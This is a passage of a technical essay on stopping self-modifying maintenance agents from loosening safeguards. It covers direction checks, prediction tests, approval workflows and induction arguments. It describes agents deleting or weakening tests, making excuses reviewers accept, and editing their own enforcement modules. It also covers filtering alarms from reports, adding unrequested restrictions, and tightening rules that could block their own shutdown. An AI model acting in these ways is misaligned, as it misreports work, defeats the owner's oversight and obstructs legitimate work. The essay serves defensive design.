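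This is good evidence against the idea that agents routinely delete tests to get their work accepted. It is weaker evidence about an agent working alone at night, because a person usually reviews a pull request before merging it, and the study doesn't include rejected pull requests. A count of deletions also misses tests that someone kept but made easier to pass. Deletion is often legitimate. Milanese and colleagues cite an older study of human programmers that found they deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed.

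Agents seldom edit the files that define build checks. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) counted 7,817 such edits among 711,923 file changes by five agents, about 1.1%. Projects accepted 67.77% of pull requests with these edits and 71.80% of those without. Builds succeeded about equally often, 75.59% of the time with the edits and 74.87% without. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code.

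Build success is the wrong measure for a safeguard, because a build that skips its security scan is more likely to succeed than one that runs it. Ghaleb's figures are consistent with careful edits, but they would look much the same if a small share of the edits had loosened a safeguard. Settling this would require classifying each edit by whether it tightened or loosened a safeguard, which the study doesn't do.

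*Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes an agent at Google that suggests fixes for failing tests. The paper includes a manual analysis of some of the suggestions that developers looked at but later replaced with their own fixes. One reason developers rejected them was that a suggestion could make the tests pass and still be irrelevant or wrong.

Some direct reports also describe agents weakening safeguards, but they are anecdotes. In *Your AI Agent is Modifying Its Own Safety Rules*, 0coCeo quotes a developer's comment from February 2026 about an agent that edited its own enforcement module to unblock itself. The account is second-hand, with no logs, and 0coCeo uses it to promote a tool. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, reports that an AI tool advised its marketing team to make a storage folder public. When the team objected, the tool replied that every company does this,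 and it offered a secure alternative only after the team firmly refused. Both stories are plausible, but neither shows how common such cases are.

### Ignoring the agent's label

The first countermeasure is to compute whether a change tightens or loosens the baseline, and to disregard what the agent calls it. Soni's runtime does this with its policy lattice, and a solver does it for more complicated rules. Labels such as "routine", "flaky" and "fix" then have no effect on who must approve the change.

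The method covers only what the owner has put in the protected set. It would not detect the shop's agent deleting the unreadable file, because the deletion changes no safeguard.

The direction check can also accept an addition that does nothing. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, lists ways the agent might cheat, including adding a test that can't fail and presenting it as validation. If the shop's agent added a thirteenth check of this kind, Flag(old) ⊆ Flag(new) would still hold, so the direction check would accept it. This could cause harm later if the owner retired an old check because the new one seemed to cover the same problem.

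When a safeguard really is faulty, the direction check correctly classifies the repair as a loosening but doesn't help decide whether to approve it. Suppose the supplier has permanently moved its downloads. The three-host list is then out of date, and the correct repair is to loosen it. The agent has to wait for the owner, so the server runs without the security fix until morning.

### Requiring a prediction of the effects

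An agent that understands its change should be able to predict what the change will do. Soni's runtime closes any proposal whose predicted effect on a set of recorded cases doesn't match the measured effect. Soni states in one place that the prediction must come from the proposal and in another that it must come from the testing pipeline. The first seems to be the intended rule, because Soni justifies it by distrust of proposers that don't understand their own changes, and a prediction from the pipeline wouldn't test that understanding.

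For the shop, it could work as follows:

1. The owner keeps a month of connection attempts, with the firewall's decision on each.
2. The agent submits a change and predicts which decisions will differ.
3. A separate program applies the change to a copy of the firewall and replays the attempts.
4. If the measured differences don't match the prediction, the program closes the proposal.

Suppose the month contains 400 attempts. The firewall allowed 60 to the packages host and 339 to the other two hosts, and blocked one to `eu.packages.example.com`. For each change below, the agent predicts that the blocked attempt will go through and nothing else will differ.

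| Proposed change | Newly allowed | Newly blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add `eu.packages.example.com` | 1 | 0 | Matches |
| Replace the packages host with `*.packages.example.com` | 1 | 60 | Closed |
| Replace the packages host with `*.example.com` | 1 | 0 | Matches |

The test catches the pattern that would have cut the shop off from its own packages host. It would also catch a tightening that does unexpected harm. If the agent proposed removing the payments host and predicted no effect, the replay would show blocked payments, and the program would close the proposal even though the direction check had accepted it.

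But the replay gives the same result whether the change adds one host or a pattern that matches countless hosts, because nobody tried to reach the others that month. The owner can add invented attempts, such as one to `x.example.com`, but only for dangers that someone has thought of. A solver finds such an attempt without anyone having to think of it first, so the prediction test should supplement the direction check, not replace it.

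An accurate prediction doesn't show that a change is safe, because an agent that knows exactly which protection it is removing can predict the result perfectly. A prediction test therefore works better against careless changes than deliberate ones. Soni doesn't report how many proposals the runtime closed because of this test, so there is no evidence yet of how much it catches in practice.

The measurement must also be independent of the change. If the agent relaxes the update check and predicts fewer alarms, the prediction will come true. Keats recommends a similar record, in which the agent writes down a hypothesis and a date for checking it. In one of the guide's sample entries, the hypothesis is that a higher threshold for skipping runs will save effort without missing anything. The entry is marked confirmed because an audit found no missed items. That conclusion is sound only if the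 audit examined the skipped runs.

When a safeguard is faulty, an accurate prediction of what a fix will change helps the person who decides whether to approve it. The owner learns more from "One blocked connection will go through, and no other recorded decision will change" than from "fix the firewall", but the prediction doesn't establish that the connection should go through.

### Using separate reviewers

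A second model or a person can look for loosenings that the agent missed or misdescribed. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to identify cheating in records of agents' work. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the programming puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

A reviewing model missed one case that resembled a maintenance task. Claude Opus 4.1 had to make Django, a web framework, stop using two outdated setting names for a database, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority over its replacement when both were present. The agent wrote code that passed the test and justified it as "backward compatibility", meaning that older configurations would keep working. The reviewer, Claude Opus 4, accepted this because the explanation was plausible and the code did support both names. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agent made up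 an excuse or misunderstood the task.

A reviewer would do better to judge the computed difference before reading the agent's reasons. Reviewing the agent's actions also helps. The Qwen Team combined better-chosen training tasks with monitoring of the agent's commands and edits. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the model solved by flagged shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. However, this happened during training, where the model could learn from the monitoring, while a reviewer in the shop can only refuse individual changes.

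Reviewers can make the same mistakes as the agent, as Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge about Ouroboros's panel. If both believe that redirects are harmless, a second opinion adds little. A reviewing model may correctly agree with the agent that a safeguard is faulty, but under a tighten-only rule its agreement is only advice to the owner.

### Keeping some tests out of the agent's reach

Making tests read-only stops an agent from cheating in the most direct way, by editing them. In *ImpossibleBench*, this was particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly that way. It didn't stop models from writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. Hiding the tests altogether brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then did worse on ordinary, solvable tasks because they couldn't see what had gone wrong.

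Fixed tests also protect only what they check. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to build a software library. When they could run the tests while working, they passed by putting the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program, and the library was unused or missing. When they had no access to the tests, they built too little of the library. In the shop, a locked test might confirm every morning that a backup file exists, even if the owner couldn't restore anything from it.

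A locked test can also be wrong. The Qwen Team found tests that required a spelling mistake in the program's output, and others unrelated to the task description. Dhuri points out that the hidden tests in that study reflect one person's reading of a rule that conflicted with the task. An agent that can neither edit such a test nor satisfy it honestly is in the same position as the agents in *ImpossibleBench*, and can pass only by damaging the program to suit the test.

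### When the safeguard really is at fault

Zhong and colleagues give an example in which the agent was right that a test was faulty. The test, for a machine-learning library, required a copied object to hold a different class from the original, when it should have held the same one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the requirement and added a comment explaining how Python treats classes. The new test appears to be correct, but the agent broke an explicit instruction to leave the tests alone, and nothing in how it worked would have prevented the same edit if its explanation had been wrong.

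Giving agents a way to stop and ask for help reduced this kind of edit. When Zhong and colleagues let the models end a task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The models' performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly.

The shop's agent should be told to "install the update or report what prevents it," so that a report counts as completing the task. If it is told only to "make the update succeed," it fails whenever the firewall blocks the update. A good report would name the blocked host, include the supplier's notice about the move, and propose the narrowest change that would work, which is to allow one exact host name and leave the nightly check as it is.

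## How people loosen a protected rule, and what a tighten-only rule costs

Suppose the shop's agent writes that report and asks to allow `eu.packages.example.com`. Under the tighten-only rule, the update now waits for the owner.

### When loosening is the right repair

Sometimes the person who reviews a loosening should approve it.

| Why the rule should be loosened | Example in the shop | Evidence that would justify it |
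|---|---|---|
| It was wrong from the start | A nightly check reports every changed file, including the day's orders | A month of alarms, all of them caused by orders |
| The system changed | The supplier moved its downloads to another host | The supplier's notice, which the owner finds without using the agent's link |
| The safeguard does harm | Accounts lock after 3 failed logins, so a stranger can lock customers out by typing wrong passwords | The log of lockouts and the complaints that followed |

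Refusing has a cost too, since it leaves the server without the security fix.

### What a request to loosen should contain

| Part of the request | Entry for the download host |
|---|---|
| Problem and evidence | The update failed because the firewall blocked the host; the supplier has announced a move |
| Proposed change | Allow `eu.packages.example.com`, for the updater's account only |
| Effect, computed by the service | One host newly permitted, nothing newly blocked |
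| Approver | The owner |
| End date | Seven days after approval |
| Log entry | The service records the request, the exact change, the decision and the time |

The computed effect matters because a command's text often doesn't reveal what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. It looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports the paper analyses, 31 involve prompts too uninformative for the user to judge.

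Approval also covers less than people tend to assume, because it applies only to the effects the owner is asked about (*Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026). If the update's installation script also edits a startup file, the owner's decision about the host does not cover that edit. The service should apply exactly the change the owner saw and send back anything further as a new request. It should still ask when an agent says the user already requested something.

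The approver has to be someone other than the proposer, which rules out the agent and any copy of it. This requirement can also rule out the owner. If the owner tells the agent to open the firewall and then approves the agent's request, nobody else has reviewed the change. A company can ask a second person to approve it. A shop with one owner could at least make such requests wait until the next day.

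*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, describes prompts in Codex and Google's Gemini CLI that ask for one specific widening of access. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the person edit a request before approving it, which helps when the request is too broad. If the agent asked for `*.example.com`, the owner could cut it down to one name and approve that. With only "yes" and "no", the owner would have to refuse and hope for a narrower request.

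When the owner refuses, the agent also can't tell whether they object to this pattern or to all patterns, so it may propose `*.packages.example.com` next. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend that tools let people say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach.

When the seven-day exception expires, the service removes the fourth host from the rule file. This tightens the rule, so it needs no further approval. The service should remove only that entry, because restoring last week's file would undo any tightening made since. Until the exception expires, the nightly comparison would report the host as drift, so the service keeps a list of current exceptions beside the baseline. This list and the clock that ends each exception belong in the protected set.

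In the shop, the owner reads the request at 07:30, uses a different computer to find the supplier's notice, and approves the one host for a week. The agent installs the fix ten minutes later. Six days later, the supplier is still using the host, so the owner makes the entry permanent and the service adds it to the baseline. If the supplier's move had been temporary, the entry would have expired on its own.

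### When the fix can't wait until morning

The update failed at 02:04, so the server went about five and a half hours without the fix. That is tolerable for most updates, but not if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability. Often the agent can reduce the risk in the meantime by tightening something else. Switching off the shop feature that depends on the outdated package needs no approval and removes most of the danger, but it loses the shop a night's sales.

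If that isn't possible, the owner needs an emergency procedure, agreed in advance:

1. The service phones the owner, and then a named deputy.
2. If neither answers within 15 minutes, the service may grant an exception from a short list that the owner has already approved, such as one exact host for one hour.
3. Something the agent can't write has to trigger the exception, such as a signed notice from the supplier that marks the fix as critical.
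4. Before it opens the firewall, the service logs the exception and sends the latest hash to the owner's outside copy.
5. Nobody but the owner can renew the exception.

The second step still counts as human approval because a person chose the host and the time limit. It would not count if the list contained an entry like "whatever the update needs". The list therefore covers only emergencies the owner foresaw. It would not have helped with the download host, whose name nobody knew beforehand, so the phone call matters most in that case.

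### Approval by habit

A carefully written request doesn't help if the person approving it doesn't read it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that users don't read the prompts, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore tested how people respond to a dangerous one. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

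The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures in support of a product that replaces such prompts, so real owners may well do better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found less alarming but still high approval rates in a simulated day of 18 agent actions. People who decided on each action approved 40% of the overreaching actions that prompts showed them. The figure was 46% where a model did the reviewing, and 67% where participants had written their own rules first. The last group saw only the actions that their rules sent to them for a decision, so the result doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless.

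Of the 107 practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, so an owner who is strict about code may be lax about permissions without noticing. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most of the rest would have trouble finding a bad approval afterwards.

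Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. They approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell over the same period. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust, but Yu and colleagues can't separate the effect of improvement from that of habit.

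People can review some kinds of requests effectively. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, probably because plans come up less often and describe something the user cares about.

Requests to loosen a protected rule can be like plans in both respects if they are rare. The tighten-only rule helps by letting the agent tighten rules without prompting anyone for approval. In a simulation, *Approve What, Exactly?* found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter, though the result depends on assumptions about how people tire.

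Showing the difference between the old and new settings may also help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected such differences when reviewing code were less likely to approve changes to production settings without scrutiny. This is only a correlation, and general carefulness may explain both behaviors.

Tired users also loosen rules permanently to avoid being asked again. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands. Many of these rules allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice is nearly everything. The shop's service should therefore have no "always allow" button for the protected set. It also shouldn't learn from past approvals, because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

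Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. That is a good argument for having a classifier screen changes before the owner reviews them, but a weaker one for letting it approve them in the owner's place. The planted commands were plainly dangerous, whereas the decision about the download host depends on whether to trust a supplier and how much risk to accept. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

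Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. With a single owner, there is no one to rotate, but the service could occasionally submit a request that the owner should refuse, and not carry it out even if approved. If the owner approves it, the approval step has stopped working, much as a baseline check has if it passes a bad settings file.

### Restrictions that pile up

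Loosening needs a person every time, while tightening needs nobody, so restrictions accumulate by default. Suppose a system notifies the owner whenever an action's risk score reaches 0.80, and the agent cuts this threshold by 5% after each near miss. After *n* cuts, the threshold is

tₙ = 0.80 × 0.95ⁿ

For illustration, suppose the agent takes 200 harmless actions a night, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.50.

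| Near misses | Threshold | Harmless actions reported each night |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 85 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 131 |

Every cut passes the direction check, and each may have been a sensible response to its near miss. But people would soon stop reading 131 false alarms a night. Five cuts as large as the one in Soni's demonstration, from 0.80 to 0.59, would have almost the same result.

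A threshold that can only fall, and can't fall below zero, has to settle somewhere, but the tighten-only rule doesn't ensure that it settles at a useful value. Soni claims that an unattended system "can only converge toward caution", but that may not make the shop safer. If the owner stops reading the alerts, the system with the strictest threshold may protect the shop least.

Soni partly answers this by requiring a self-tuned threshold to miss fewer dangerous cases than the fixed default without raising more false alarms. On three sets of recorded cases held back from the tuning, the share of missed cases fell from 0.50, 0.58 and 0.67 to zero, while the false-alarm rate stayed at zero. The runtime applies the same comparison to the policy changes it proposes. In the table, that comparison would stop the cuts at the tenth, when the threshold first drops below 0.50, if the recordings included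 a harmless action that scored just under 0.50.

That proviso is the weak point, because its reliability depends on the recordings. If 300 harmless cases produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be about 1%, by a common statistical rule of thumb. For the shop, that would mean two false alarms a night, which is bearable, but with only 30 recorded cases there could be 20. Soni plans to set a false-alarm budget before putting the runtime into production, but has no results from it yet, and the figures so far come from Soni's own tests. Still, the condition improves on the bare rule and is worth copying for anyone who lets an agent tighten alert thresholds.

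Many restrictions have no false-alarm rate to measure. spacebrr's *the agents were writing their own rules. we didn't ask them to* (2026) is an operator's account of a group of agents that shared prompts. Over 30 days the agents made dozens of additions to those prompts, all constraints, and removed none. After a bad change, one agent added a rule against changing the build process without a prior decision. The rule was reasonable on its own, but it slowed down routine work for every agent from then on. No agent noticed the pattern while editing, because each started without any memory of the others' edits.

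The post describes only one project, and it blames the way developers train models without testing that explanation. Its remedy is still worth borrowing. Each piece of the prompt now has a label showing whether the founder or an agent wrote it. Under a tighten-only rule, the agent still couldn't delete its own old restrictions, but the labels would show the owner which ones nobody had asked for.

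Tightenings can have end dates too. The owner could decide in advance that any restriction the agent adds will lapse after 30 days unless the owner keeps it. The setting would then return to the value the owner approved, never to a laxer one. An attacker could wait out the 30 days, so the agent should be able to renew a restriction, which is itself a tightening. The owner could then see from the log which emergency measures had in effect become permanent.

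### Building around a locked file

An agent that can't edit a faulty file may leave the fault and write more code to work around it. Nitu's *Claude Refused to Let My Self-Evolving AI Edit Its Own Files* describes an agent that had long improved itself by rewriting its own code. A guard in the software it ran on began to treat some of its files as suspicious and told the model not to change them. One of the locked files had a bug that made notifications read "Infinityd since last check-in". The fix would have taken one line, but the agent instead wrote a new module, and a second program that corrected the messages after the locked file produced them.

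The lock was a false alarm, since the agent had written the files itself and they were harmless. A later version of the software no longer contained the guard's warning, but the agent's prompt still contained the rule against touching locked files. In its post, Claude, the model behind the agent, presents the workaround as good engineering. The workaround may have been good engineering, but the shop would have had to maintain two extra pieces of code to avoid a one-line repair.

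The same technique is more worrying when the locked file is a safeguard. If the shop's agent can't edit a nightly check that raises false alarms, it could leave the check intact and add a program that removes those alarms from the report before the owner reads it. Whatever carries the results to the owner therefore needs the same protection as the check, and the agent needs an easy way to report that a locked file is wrong.

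### Tightening that does damage

On 2 July 2019, a new security rule took down the services of Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. BYU-SE's *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* says an engineer added a firewall rule against a common type of attack on web pages. Checking each request against the rule took so much processing time that everything behind the firewall failed for 27 minutes. A person made this change, but a tighten-only rule would let an agent make the same kind of edit alone.

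In the shop, the agent could do similar damage by removing the payments host or the packages host. The owner can prevent both by adding payments and updates to the lower bound on permissions, the set of actions that no tightening may block.

A lower bound wouldn't have caught Cloudflare's rule, which made legitimate requests fail without forbidding them. Only running the rule would have revealed the problem. The agent's tightenings could therefore start with a trial period, in which a separate program tests a payment and an update every minute and undoes the change if either fails. The owner would have to approve this in advance, because undoing a tightening is a loosening. The program should also alert the owner each time it undoes a change, since an attacker might cause a failure deliberately to get a restriction lifted.

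### Keeping the power to stop the agent

The people trying to end Cloudflare's outage had a command that could switch the firewall off worldwide, but they had trouble reaching it. The internal control panel relied on Cloudflare's own login service, which was down. Some staff later found that a security feature had disabled their credentials because they rarely used the panel. That tightening is sensible on most days, but it locks out people who need the panel only in an emergency.

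A maintenance agent could also tighten rules in ways that weaken its owner's control. It might close the port that carries the stop command, disable the owner's little-used administrator account, or require a second approval before anyone can restart an older version. Each change permits less than before, so a direction check based only on permissions would accept it. The agent might make these changes without intending to protect itself, since all three look like ordinary security advice.

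The agent must therefore not be allowed to tighten the rules on stopping, replacing or rolling back the agent. The constitution of Ouroboros has such a rule, which Razzhigaev and colleagues call the emergency-stop invariant. The operator's `/panic` command must stop everything at once, and "no agent code, prompt, or constitutional argument may delay or circumvent it". Ruling out arguments is wise, because an agent could make a plausible one. If it runs the shop's nightly checks, it could argue that stopping it also stops the checks, which would count as a loosening if the agent did it. That argument fails because the person who stops the agent has the authority to loosen.

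A written rule would not be enough without the supervisor, the separate program that acts on `/panic` before the agent receives it. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no episode in which the agent resisted a shutdown, but they describe an episode in which most of its uncommitted work was deleted and a rescue mechanism built earlier started up before an operator reset. The mechanism did no harm, but they take the episode as a reason to keep any mechanism that preserves the agent's work separate from the operator's power over the agent. Such a mechanism may change as the agent develops, but the operator's power must not.

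For the shop, this means a stop command that doesn't depend on the agent, on firewall rules it can tighten, or on a login it can disable. The hosting company's control panel would work if the agent has no account there. The owner should use it to stop the agent every few months, partly to check that it works and partly so that no security feature treats the account as abandoned.

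## Whether protection lasts through many rounds of self-modification

An owner can check a single change carefully, but a maintenance agent that improves itself every night may make thousands, and each change affects the agent that proposes the next one. The usual argument that safeguards will survive all these changes is by induction.

### The argument by induction

Call whatever decides if a change takes effect the gate. In the shop, this is the direction check together with the service that applies its verdicts. Let V₀ be the first version of the system, V₁ the version after one accepted change, and so on. As before, I(V) means that V satisfies every invariant. The argument has two steps:

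1. I(V₀) is true, because the owner checked the first version.
2. If I(Vₜ) is true and the gate accepts a change that turns Vₜ into Vₜ₊₁, then I(Vₜ₊₁) is true.

It follows that I(Vₜ) is true for every *t*. For example, if the shop's firewall permits only approved hosts tonight, and no accepted change can add an unapproved one, it will still permit only approved hosts in ten years. The advantage is that nobody has to predict what the agent will be like by then.

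The second step depends on four premises.

| Premise | How it could fail in the shop |
|---|---|
| Every change passes through the gate | A package's installation script edits the firewall rules directly |
| The agent can't alter the gate | The agent updates a library that the direction check uses |
| The gate's verdicts are correct | The check reads a wildcard as an exact host name |
| The invariant captures the safety the owner wants | The agent sends customer records to a host on the approved list |

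A single failure can have lasting effects. If the gate lets an unapproved host through once, the next change starts from a version that violates the invariant, so the argument no longer applies. A gate that only compares each version with the previous one would then let the host remain indefinitely, which is another reason to have a fixed floor. If the failure weakens the gate itself, its later verdicts also become less reliable.

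### How rare mistakes add up

Suppose the gate wrongly accepts 0.5% of attempted loosenings. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

For 200 attempts, this is about 63%.

| Share of loosenings the gate misses | 50 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

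To keep the chance of even one loosening getting through below 5% over 200 attempts, the gate could miss only about one loosening in 3,900. Tightenings and harmless edits don't count as attempts, so an agent that rarely proposes a loosening takes longer to reach 200.

In practice, a check's mistakes are seldom independent. If a direction check misreads one kind of wildcard, it will do so every time, so how often this error loosens the firewall depends on how often the agent uses that wildcard. Retries increase the risk, because an agent that rewords a refused change until something passes is in effect searching for the check's weak points, even if it is only trying to finish the job.

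*Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) adds up the gate's miss rates over all steps and calls the sum the total risk budget. The chance of at least one miss can't exceed this sum, whether or not the misses are independent. If the gate misses 0.5% of attempts to loosen the baseline, the chance of at least one miss in 10 attempts is at most 5%. Over 200 attempts the sum reaches 100%, so it no longer limits that chance, and one loosening gets through on average.

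A gate that runs indefinitely therefore needs a miss rate that falls fast enough for its sum over all attempts to stay finite. If the rate is 0.5% for the first attempt, a quarter of that for the second, a ninth for the third and so on, the total never exceeds 0.83%. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can meet this condition and still keep accepting useful changes.

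The answer depends on whether the gate is a classifier or a verifier. A classifier judges a change by its measurable features, and some unsafe changes have features similar to those of safe ones. To miss fewer unsafe changes, it has to reject more safe ones. Scrivens proves that if a classifier's miss rate falls along a schedule like the one above, its expected number of accepted useful changes stays finite even over an unlimited run. A verifier accepts only changes that it can prove safe, so it can have a miss rate of zero and still accept some useful changes. For a risk budget of 1 over a million steps, Scrivens calculates a maximum of about 87 useful changes for a classifier and about 500,000 for a verifier.

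These figures come from a mathematical model, but they are a good reason to prefer a solver to a panel of language models for the direction check. A sound solver catches every loosening within the logic it covers. But the tighten-only rule sends every proposed loosening to a person, and people make mistakes at a steady rate, as classifiers do. Even an owner who refuses 95% of bad requests has a 51% chance of approving at least one of the first 14.

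### Whether an agent would keep its own constraints

Protection seems much more likely to last through many rounds of self-modification if the agent has no reason to try to loosen its baselines. Theorists have studied whether a self-modifying agent would keep its original goals, but they have paid less attention to whether it would keep its safeguards.

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a goal-directed system will usually protect its goals from change. The system judges a proposed new goal by its present one, and a future version with a different goal would normally do less to achieve the present one. For example, a system whose goal is to win at chess would win fewer games if it no longer had that goal.

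Whether protection lasts through many rounds of self-modification depends on how the agent evaluates the future, as Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016).

| How the agent evaluates a change to itself | What follows |
|---|---|
| It scores future events by whatever goal it will have then | It has reason to adopt a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy |
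| It ignores the possibility that its actions will change it | It may change its own goal by accident |
| It predicts how the change will affect its later actions, and scores the results by its present goal | It avoids changes that would harm its present goal |

An agent told to keep the shop's nightly checks passing could behave like the agent in the first row. If it counts next month's passes using next month's version of the checks, it can easily score well by weakening them now.

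An agent that preserves its goal perfectly may not preserve its constraints. If the goal is to keep the software up to date, a firewall rule that blocks an update is an obstacle, and the agent has a reason to remove it. Preserving the goal protects the constraint only if the constraint is part of the goal. But an agent whose goal includes "the firewall permits three hosts" might also resist when the owner legitimately adds a fourth. The tighten-only rule avoids this problem by placing the constraint outside the agent and giving a person the authority to relax it. These theories also describe agents with an explicit goal and consistent reasoning, so they apply only loosely to language models.

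**Requiring a proof for each change.** Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile according to its utility function. This comes close to the inductive argument with a gate that never errs. Useful proofs about large programs and the outside world are very hard to find, however, so such a machine might change almost nothing. If the utility function gives no weight to a safeguard, the machine could also correctly prove that removing it is worthwhile.

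There is a further problem when the program replaces the part of itself that checks proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, considered an agent that builds a successor. The successor will act whenever it can prove that an action is safe, so before approving it, the agent needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system T, Löb's theorem gets in the way:

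if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ

Here □φ means "T can prove φ". The theorem implies that T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only if it can already prove φ. The agent therefore can't give blanket approval to its successor's proofs. It could approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation would have to reason in a weaker system than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored several partial solutions.

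The obstacle matters less for the shop because the same external gate checks every version's proposals, so the agent doesn't have to vouch for its successor. It would matter again if the agent could replace the gate, since the old gate generally couldn't prove that an equally powerful new one was sound. That is a good theoretical reason to let only a person replace the direction check.

### The two-gate rule

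An agent can also get worse by making a change that it has correctly proved will raise its utility. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that change how they learn, but only after proving that a change immediately raises their utility. If the utility rewards fitting the available data and gives even a small bonus for a more flexible model, the agent can keep proving that adding flexibility raises its utility, until its model fits every example it has seen and predicts new ones badly.

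Wang and colleagues measure flexibility as capacity, which for yes-or-no predictions is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. They prove that general guarantees about learning survive self-modification if and only if there is a fixed upper limit on the capacity of everything the agent can turn itself into. Their two-gate rule imposes such a limit. A change must pass both of these tests:

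- **Validation:** E(new) ≤ E(old) − (2ε + τ)
- **Capacity:** the new model belongs to a family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K

E is the error measured on test examples kept separate from the training data, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. Each measurement may differ from the true error by up to ε, so a change must lower E by at least 2ε + τ to be accepted. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of changes. If the true error starts at 0.40, the best achievable value is 0.20 and τ is 0.01, the agent can make at most 20 changes.

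Unlike the chance of a miss in the earlier table, the chance that the guarantee fails doesn't grow with the number of edits, because ε is large enough to cover every model in the permitted family at once. If the measurements are accurate for all of these models, the agent can try any number of them in any order. The same test examples can be used for every edit, provided nobody uses them to choose K, ε or τ.

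The shop could apply the same idea to a setting with few possible values. If the owner reviews and approves lockout limits of 3, 4 and 5, that one review covers any number of later switches among them. The agent could then go from 3 back to 5 without asking, as it could with only a fixed floor.

The two-gate rule protects an agent's ability to learn, but not its security. A version that leaks customer records could still have low error and a small capacity. It is also unclear how much the capacity limit matters in practice, since modern neural networks often predict well despite exceeding such limits. Wang and colleagues reply that the risk builds up over hundreds of edits. In one of their experiments, the final test loss was modestly higher for an agent without a limit (0.409) than for one with a limit (0.350).

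### Soni's six releases

The best published record of invariants holding as a system grows comes from Soni's runtime, Antahkarana. Soni built the first version, then made six more releases and rechecked the invariants at each one.

| What the release added | New invariants | Possible states or cases checked |
|---|---|---|
| Model serving, answers with cited evidence, nightly memory clean-up | None | None |
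| Long-term memory with provable deletion | 4 | 273 |
| An agent that uses tools in parallel | 5 | 273 |
| Declining to answer when unsure, and signed records | 6 | Sampled tests instead |
| Many agents running at once | 5 | 148 |
| Improvement of the system's own abilities, with limits on where the results may go | 6 | 72 and 8 |

The six original invariants held throughout with their wording unchanged, while the test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests, all of which passed. The first release in the table needed no new invariants, which is encouraging because developers would probably soon abandon the method if every feature required a new guarantee.

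The formal part of this evidence is narrow. The largest model has 291 states, and rechecking a model after each release gives the same result unless someone has changed the model. The evidence that the growing program still behaves like the model comes from the replayed records and from monitors that, as Soni acknowledges, only sample the running system. Soni also reports that the invariants have continued to hold, but as an observation, not a proof about future releases. The releases were mostly development work, which is a weaker test than an agent rewriting its own safeguards.

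The evidence on self-improvement comes from the last release, which includes a gate that accepts a change only if it brings a verified gain in correct answers and withstands a set of attacks. In a run with a small language model, accuracy on questions held back for testing rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that lowered its accuracy. It accepted no changes on tasks that a capable model could already do. This was a single run, but correct answers are the right thing to measure, because a model's stated confidence is easy to inflate.

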